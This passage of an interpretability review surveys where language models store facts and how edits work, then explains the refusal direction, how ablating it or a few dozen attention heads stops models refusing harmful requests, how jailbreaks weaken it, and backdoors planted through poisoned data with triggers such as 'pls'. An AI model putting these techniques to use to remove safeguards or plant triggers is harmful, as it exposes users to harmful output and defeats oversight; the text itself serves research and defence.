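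Training on a task can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, during fine-tuning on the name task, self-repair for head 9.9 grew roughly in proportion to training time until an abrupt shift. This result is preliminary and covers a single head, but it suggests that self-repair measured in one version of a model may change with further training.

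The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't seem to cover every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda report informally that later layers don't appear to compensate for ablated induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token. Later layers may need the output of these heads on almost every input, with no later head able to supply it in time. The S-inhibition heads in the name task are also hard to fit into the hypothesis, because they form one step in a sequence across layers and don't write a draft of the answer. If the hypothesis is right, compensation should be strongest for heads that write an answer directly to the output, and weaker for the earlier heads they depend on.

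## Where factual recall is located

Factual recall needs some components to collect information about a subject and others to write the answer to the output. Studies from 2021 and 2022 suggested that a single fact might be stored in a few neurons or one MLP layer, where engineers could rewrite or delete it. Later work supports much of their account of how recall works, but not the idea that each fact is stored in its own separate location.

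### From the subject to the answer

The correct completion of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced about 1,200 such facts through each of two models, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here "Music", where the early MLP layers add information about the company. Geva and colleagues translated the residual stream at this position into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share of them appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the MLP outputs at this position over ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

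Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt. In somewhat later layers, attention heads at that token extract the answer from the enriched representation of the subject. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

In GPT-2 XL, the right answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads do more than copy a finished answer, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the residual stream at the subject when a head extracted it. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped the subject to the answer. Part of the stored knowledge therefore seems to be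 in attention heads, although most attempts to edit facts change only MLPs.

### Causal tracing

The evidence that made MLP layers the main target came from causal tracing, a form of denoising that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It compares three runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores one activation h, at one token and layer, to its clean value. The effect of h is

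IE = P(Seattle | noise, h restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged this indirect effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

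"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" infers from causal tracing experiments that middle MLP layers look up a subject's properties, which attention later copies to the last token. It also conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

To test the idea, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing, or ROME. It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is the vector that the layer adds to the stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W with

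Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ,  Λ = (v − Wk) / ( (C⁻¹k)ᵀk )

Here v is the new value, and C = KKᵀ summarizes the keys K that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia and averaged k over short random texts that end with the subject. To find v, they searched for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" with little change to how it completes "Space Needle is a".

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the subject now retrieves the new value. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. This change is zero for some keys, but a subject whose neuron activations resemble the Space Needle's also receives part of the new value.

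Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for the purpose. Across 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the original prompt but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

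Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where the average effects in tracing had also been largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. But a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new fact without showing that it held the old one.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had made a more specific claim. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons. For each neuron they computed

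Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal value and P is the probability of the right answer as a function of the neuron's value w. The score sums up how the probability responds as the neuron rises from zero to its normal value. They kept neurons that scored highly on many different prompts for the same fact, and called them knowledge neurons.

On average, a fact had 4.13 knowledge neurons. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. The total is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. The interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%.

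These effects are much larger than those of a baseline that picked neurons by activation alone, but zeroing the neurons still left most of the right answer's probability in place. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the neurons' output weights to replace one fact with another, the model ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of cases. They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of 20 neurons. Erasing places of birth this way doubled the model's perplexity on that relation, a measure that rises as the right answers become less probable. The perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%.

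*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for singular determiners ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"), with scores as concentrated as those for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but tends to occur with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words appear together. Suppressing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form.

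Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, though this depends partly on how one defines knowledge. For removal, it matters more that the selected neurons shift the probabilities of possible answers but do not determine which answer the model gives.

*Darkness Visible* (2026), a replication, applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts in one layer and found largely the same neurons each time, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Zeroing the 20 top-ranked neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points. In this layer, at least, these neurons seem to promote common function words over the answer. A neuron can have a high attribution score because it influences many predictions, without storing any of the facts involved.

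*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports MLP neurons in early layers that each respond to one entity across different prompts, and to its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. For many entities, activating such a neuron at a placeholder token let the model recall facts about that entity. If so, these neurons represent subjects rather than individual facts, and ablating one would probably affect everything the model recalls about its subject. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) notes that models often store more facts than they have neurons, so neurons can't correspond to facts one to one. It proposes sparse autoencoder features as a better unit.

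### Tracing does not predict where to edit

If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Edits to this model usually changed layers between 4 and 9, but tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20 for many of the facts.

For each fact, they applied ROME separately at nine layers and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement,

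rewrite score = ( p′ − p ) / ( 1 − p )

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between score and tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They then asked how much of the variance in the scores each factor could explain:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
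| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, then, the tracing result for the particular fact adds almost nothing.

One reason to be cautious about this result is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

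They also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by minimizing the probability of the true answer. Across these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the goal was to force the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, which is of little practical interest. Tracing was no more useful for erasure than for other goals, even though a fact's location would seem to matter most there.

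### Possible explanations

Hase and colleagues suggest that finding where a fact is represented is a different problem from finding where to edit it. Tracing finds where activations carry information about the fact during a run, while editing requires a place where changing the weights will alter the output. As with other denoising results, the activations that tracing finds may result from computation in earlier layers.

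An edit may also override a fact without changing the layers that store it. A strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others add to the residual stream. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. But, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

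Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a third explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the subject's activations and the model would still answer "German". On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the older finding that enrichment happens early.

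Hochman and colleagues then searched for the layers that the subject had to pass through before that point. To try skipping a layer, they gave it activations from a prompt about Bill Gates instead. The remaining paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding, and 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer. No single layer retrieved the fact. They propose that an edit succeeds when it changes any necessary step on the path, wherever the fact is stored.

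When the search continued into later layers, it found a different working path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models ever use them without an intervention. But ablation is an intervention, so a fact with an alternative path may survive the loss of its usual one, even if later layers don't compensate.

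Tracing may also be too unstable to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. There is therefore no obvious layer to edit to change the fact for all three wordings.

Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch, but they do not accept the conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They think the problem comes from looking only at MLP weights, and that an account that included attention as well might guide better edits.

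### What newer models show

Engineers still use tracing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes localization as a standard first step in knowledge editing, and *Moir* (2026) used tracing to choose which layers to edit in six recent model configurations. In Qwen3, the layer with the largest effect moved from 8 to 14 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a location found in one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

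In other types of model, tracing has sometimes helped predict where edits will work. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked text over several steps. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers.

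These results conflict less with the findings of Hase and colleagues than they may seem to, because the two concern different questions. A correlation across layers shows that tracing can identify a region that is good for editing on average, as Meng and colleagues had also found. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a single fact does not reveal the best layer for editing that fact, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same in other models. Deleting one fact while sparing its neighbors requires this fact-specific information.

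Even the type of layer most involved in recall seems to vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues traced recall in 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). Early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT models and Llama-3.2-1B, while early attention layers had the largest effects in Qwen-based models. The evidence for Qwen is mixed, because blocking those attention layers in a second tracing experiment barely reduced the effect. Only a stronger intervention, which zeroed five consecutive layers, supported the role of attention.

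The importance of the last subject token has held up better. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effects at that token in GPT-J, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The study traced general rules, such as formulas, and found that the layers with the strongest effects depended on how the prompt presented the rule. In GPT-J, effects peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for concrete instances of the same rules.

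### Several mechanisms add up to one answer

So far the search has been for the place where a fact is stored. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked at how the answer emerges at the last token, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four mechanisms that each raise the logit of "Italy":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and write properties of it, such as Italy or Rome. They do so even when the prompt asks for something else. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, a subject head still promotes "basketball".
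- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and favor the right answer somewhat.
- MLP layers at the last token promote many countries at once, much like relation heads.

Most of these mechanisms can't answer the question alone, but their contributions overlap on the right answer. Invented numbers show what this means for deletion:

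| Logits from | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All together | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Without subject heads | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Without subject and mixed heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating the subject heads lowers the logit for Italy by 2, but Italy is still the top answer. Italy stops scoring higher than Spain only when the mixed heads are ablated too. Even then, Italy remains among the most likely answers because the relation heads and MLPs raise the logits for every country. Ablating those as well would damage the model's answers about other places.

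Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads most often involved in extraction each encode hundreds of mappings from subjects to attributes, so many facts share the same heads. The part of recall specific to the Colosseum is mostly the information that early layers write into the residual stream at its last token. This may be why edits at the last subject token are fairly selective, although the model also uses that stream to recall every other fact about the Colosseum.

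Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset and counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten predicted tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but the proportions may well differ in current models.

### What edits leave behind

An edit to a fact should carry over to paraphrases and consequences of that fact and leave other facts unchanged. ROME does well on simple paraphrases, but Niu and colleagues found that small changes of wording could make it fail. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

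Edits also often fail when the question is reversed. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, the editing method ROME changed the prompted answer in over 96% of cases, but did much worse on reversed questions and synonyms. Meng and colleagues had already noted that each direction needs its own edit. The recall mechanism may explain this. Early layers enrich the representation of "Canada" and later heads extract "Ottawa" from it, but nothing in this process leads from "Ottawa" back to "Canada". Chughtai and colleagues propose the same explanation for the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

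Edits also spread poorly to related facts. In an example from *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), a model edited to make Keir Starmer the British prime minister should also give a new answer about the prime minister's spouse. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found high success on the edited fact but much lower success on questions that combine it with other facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editors guided by causal tracing also often disturb similar but unrelated facts.

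Some of the apparent success of model editing may not involve the meaning of the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated questions, where the new answer no longer makes sense, and concluded that most of the measured gains came from shortcuts that make the model more likely to produce the new words.

ROME usually suppresses the old fact without removing it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single sparse mask on a small set of ROME edits to disable whatever the edits had in common. The mask restored the original answer for over 80% of those edits and for 70% of edits it had not been trained on. Suppression may be enough for correcting an error, but not for deleting dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights anyone can download.

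A model may also recover a deleted fact indirectly. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests whether a model can deduce an edited fact from others that remain. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models that reason in writing before answering often mention related facts first, and that this helps them recall the one they need. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash such facts improved its recall even with reasoning turned off. These models were unedited, but the result suggests that testing a deletion only with direct questions could miss knowledge the model can still recover by writing out related facts.

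## Where refusal is located

Chat models learn to decline some requests, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A single internal signal could control all refusals, because refusal is one response to many different prompts, unlike factual recall, where each prompt needs its own answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal, a direction in the residual stream, in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Deleting this direction largely stops the models from refusing.

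### The refusal direction

To estimate the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream h at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt. They then subtracted the averages:

r = mean of h (harmful) − mean of h (harmless),  r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Differences in topic and wording within each set mostly average out, leaving what separates the two sets. Directional ablation, h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂, tested whether the direction is necessary. It removed the direction throughout the network, so later layers could not restore the signal as backup heads do in the name task. The models then answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse. To test whether the direction is sufficient, r was added to the residual stream on harmless instructions, and the models refused those too.

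Many attention heads and MLP neurons can write along the direction r̂, and deleting it removes part of the output of all of them at once. So the experiment shows that refusal depends on a single direction, but not that only a few components produce it.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization instead of averaging to search for directions that increase refusal when added, stop it when deleted, and otherwise leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the averaged direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while deleting an optimized one lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

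They then searched for whole regions of such vectors, in the form of a cone:

R = { λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ },  with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The bᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and every vector in the cone should control refusal. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative one would work against refusal. All the tested models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled vectors had weak effects, especially in small models.

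If deleting either of two directions in a cone stops refusal, then refusal depends on both. The directions are therefore not backups for each other, and there are more ways to break refusal than if it depended on a single direction.

Perpendicular directions do not always belong to separate mechanisms. Deleting a unit direction v from the residual stream h leaves the component along a perpendicular direction u unchanged at that point, since u·(h − (v·h)v) = u·h when u·v = 0. But later layers read the altered stream and may then write less along u. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B, where deleting either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

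They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that deleting one direction not change how closely the residual stream aligns with the other at any layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it. Deleting each one had a partial effect, and the effects added up when they deleted several together. Deleting averaged directions from several layers did not produce this gain. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. However, the search trained every direction on the same target responses, which may have kept it from finding others.

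### Different kinds of refusal, one control

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected 11 sets of prompts that models should refuse or tend to refuse. Some ask for help with crimes or hate speech, some are too vague to answer, some assume that the model has a body, and some are harmless but sound dangerous. They computed a separate direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

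Adding any of the 11 directions still had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together until the models refused nearly everything, so no direction made them better at telling the two apart. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. Those from vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from requests that assume a body made the models stress that they aren't human.

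Deletion gave different results. In Gemma, deleting a direction computed from a single set stopped less than 2% of refusals to harmful prompts for eight of the 11 sets, and at most 14% for the others. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 81%. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because Joad and colleagues also write that deleting their main safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse. That is hard to reconcile with this test, where deleting the same direction stopped 2% to 14% of refusals across the three models.

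Distinct directions can act as one control if they share a component. In a simplified model, each direction is the sum of a shared vector c and a specific vector sₖ, all of equal length and perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to the typical value in Gemma. Adding any of them pushes the stream along c, so all of them increase refusal. But deleting one direction leaves 1/√2, or 71%, of c's length. Averaging all 11 shrinks the specific parts relative to c, so deleting the average leaves only 1/√12, or 29%. If this model is roughly right, Arditi and colleagues found something close to the shared part, because they averaged over many kinds of harmful prompt.

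Joad and colleagues found a small core of sparse autoencoder features that recurs across kinds of refusal, and a longer list of features specific to one style or subject. Adding the average direction of ten refusal features reproduced the general increase in refusal, while adding random features had much less effect. They also cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones, which suggests that refusal may have backups.

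### Judging harm and refusing

Because the averages compare harmful with harmless prompts, r could represent the model's assessment of harm rather than its decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

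They also computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position. After each harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

A reader commenting on a forum post by Zhao and colleagues objected that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mostly produce words that express refusal, rather than a decision to decline. The objection weakens the half of the test that adds the refusal direction. Adding it could favor "No" simply because the word is common in refusals, so the answer doesn't show that the assessment of harm stayed the same. The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction.

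A model can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions suppressed refusal but left their internal signal of harm largely unchanged. That signal can also be used to detect harmful prompts. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

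*HARC* (2026) found that the signals for harm and refusal are also separable while the model is writing its response. With two of the three jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) it examined, both signals became strong during the response, but too late to change it.

### Layers, heads and neurons

Directions show where the refusal signal passes, but not which weights produce it. To find out, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They then tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model refused, and on 100 harmless prompts chosen to reveal excessive refusal. The results below are for a 28-layer model based on Qwen2:

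| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| All weights in layers 0–13 | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in layers 14–27 | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights transferred far more refusal than the attention weights, both in this model and in a second pair based on Llama 3.1 8B. MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention in both architectures, so the comparison is between unequal shares of the network. The MLP weights also transferred much of the unwanted refusal of harmless prompts.

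Zong and colleagues emphasize layers 8 to 11, which were the best block of four MLP layers in all six of their searches. But this block restored only 13 of the 100 refusals, and the block at layers 20 to 23 restored 11. In the Llama pair, no single block restored more than 2 of 30. The blocks' effects also aren't additive. Copying six of the seven MLP blocks restored 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced the number to 61. Most of the transferable refusal therefore depends on combinations of blocks across the network.

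Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for the heads that write the refusal signal. They scored each head by how much its output o at the last token lies along the refusal direction:

s = |o·r| / ‖r‖

The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. After Huang and colleagues ablated the top 50 of Llama 3's 1,024 heads (about 5%), the model gave detailed answers to harmful requests. They ranked the heads separately for each prompt, so the 50 heads were not always the same. The score also ignores the sign of o·r, so it can select heads that work against refusal.

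Ablating more heads did not always reduce the number of replies that looked like refusals. With 200 heads ablated, an early Qwen model began 46% of its replies to harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". These replies would be classified as refusals if apologies were counted, but they more likely show that the model had stopped working properly.

Other researchers found refusal heads lower in the network. Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, located safety heads mainly in early layers. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the most influential heads in the lower layers of Qwen3-4B. This model can write out its reasoning before answering, and when that mode is off, it receives an empty reasoning section. Yan and colleagues selected heads that attend strongly to the empty section when the prompt is harmful. Ablating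 these heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's replies would be.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Heads that write along the refusal direction must act late enough for a refusal signal to exist, while a head selected for what it attends to may supply information that later components turn into refusal. Copying weights tests which changes made by safety training are enough to restore refusal. A head could start writing the refusal signal because safety training changed the MLPs before it, even if the head's own weights hardly changed. MLP layers and heads can therefore both be important, but the shares these studies report can't be added together. The different depths reported for heads may still reflect real differences between models.

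According to Zong and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that the regions critical for safety made up about 3% of a model's parameters. Some researchers have reported that changing a single neuron can stop refusal, although that neuron may depend on many earlier components.

A small set of neurons that supports one behavior may also support others. When Yan and colleagues set the neurons most associated with refusal to zero, the rate of harmful responses rose by about 13 percentage points on average. But accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 18 points, compared with 7 points when the same number of random neurons were set to zero. The neurons that support refusal also seem to support mathematical reasoning.

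### Why concentration makes refusal brittle

If many refusals depend on one signal, anything that weakens it affects all of them, and a jailbreak can weaken it without changing any weights. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary harmful prompts with jailbreak versions in Llama 2 by adding up the scores of the eight highest-scoring attention heads for each prompt. The totals were consistently lower for the jailbreaks, though different jailbreaks weakened different heads.

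Harmless training can also weaken refusal. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on school mathematics problems with written solutions, and the share of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on the same questions with a simple copying task left that share almost unchanged, so learning to reason, rather than the style of the text, seems to have weakened refusal. This fits their finding that refusal and mathematics share neurons.

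The concentration may partly result from the way engineers write refusals for training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, analyzed the gradient that training sends to the last-layer activation when a refusal begins with token t:

g = Wp − w_t

Here w_t is the output vector of token t, p is the list of predicted probabilities for all tokens, and W contains all the output vectors. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same term −w_t, and training tends to push the activations in one direction. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies. For the opening tokens alone it is

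stable rank = 1 / f

where f is the share of refusals with the most common opening token. If 80% begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10.

The gradients also depend on W and p, so variety in the openings need not carry over to the activations. It did to some extent in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where more varied openings went with higher stable ranks in both gradients and activations. Deleting a single direction also had less effect on refusal when the openings were more varied. Variety in the openings is a plausible cause of these differences, but the evidence comes from one small model.

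### Training that spreads refusal

Huang and colleagues tried to spread refusal over more heads by disabling a random half of the heads at each step while fine-tuning on refusals, so that the model couldn't rely on any particular head. Dropout may have encouraged backup heads in GPT-2 in a similar way. After this training, harmful responses increased much more slowly as they ablated more heads. Against one automated jailbreak, the rate of harmful responses fell from 71% to 0% in Llama 2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen2.

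General ability fell slightly. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.0 to 63.8, and Llama 2's score on a science test fell from 44.2 to 41.7. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the method or their limited training data caused such drops. Weaker dropout reduced general ability more. Refusal of harmless prompts hardly changed, but it was already high, at about 80% in Llama 2 on a test designed to provoke it.

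Spreading refusal over more heads does not necessarily spread it over more directions, because a hundred heads can still write along the same vector. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) tries to spread it over more directions by changing the refusals themselves. "Abliteration" is an informal name for removing refusal through directional ablation. The paper's training examples begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, and then give an ethical reason. After directional ablation, three models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests. The ablation also lowered the Llama 2 model's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8. One drawback of the training is that refusals become longer in normal use.

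Other defenses leave refusal concentrated but make the signal harder to exploit. *HARC* fine-tunes a model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognizing harm is more likely to lead to refusal. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later weights to recognize them, which makes the direction harder to estimate. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the refusal score under ablation by only 2 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the refusal score by 15 points but did more damage to general ability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists several training defenses with large reported gains but notes that some largely failed under a stronger test.

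## Where backdoors are located, and whether they can be cut out

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted output. For example, a backdoored model might refuse harmful requests unless they end in "pls". The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the unwanted behavior appears. A backdoor can come from a few dozen poisoned examples, whereas refusal comes from broad safety training, so a backdoor seems more likely than refusal to occupy a small part of the network that engineers could cut out.

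### Why planted backdoors are a useful test case

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know its trigger and behavior, and they can train a control model that differs only in never having seen the poisoned examples. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one for each configuration in *ToxScreen*, their benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

A twin helps to separate the backdoor from other effects of the poisoned training. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) runs a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. The score g is the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the original one. The first subscript below gives the model (clean or poisoned) and the second gives the input (clean or triggered):

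g_PT − g_CC = (g_CT − g_CC) + (g_PC − g_CC) + I

I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

Suppose the clean model scores −4 without the trigger and −3.5 with it, and the poisoned model scores −3 without the trigger and 5 with it. The trigger alone adds 0.5, the poisoned weights alone add 1, and their combination, I, adds another 7.5. The backdoor is mostly this last term. Comparing the two models only on triggered input would give 8.5, which includes the 1 that the poisoned weights add on their own.

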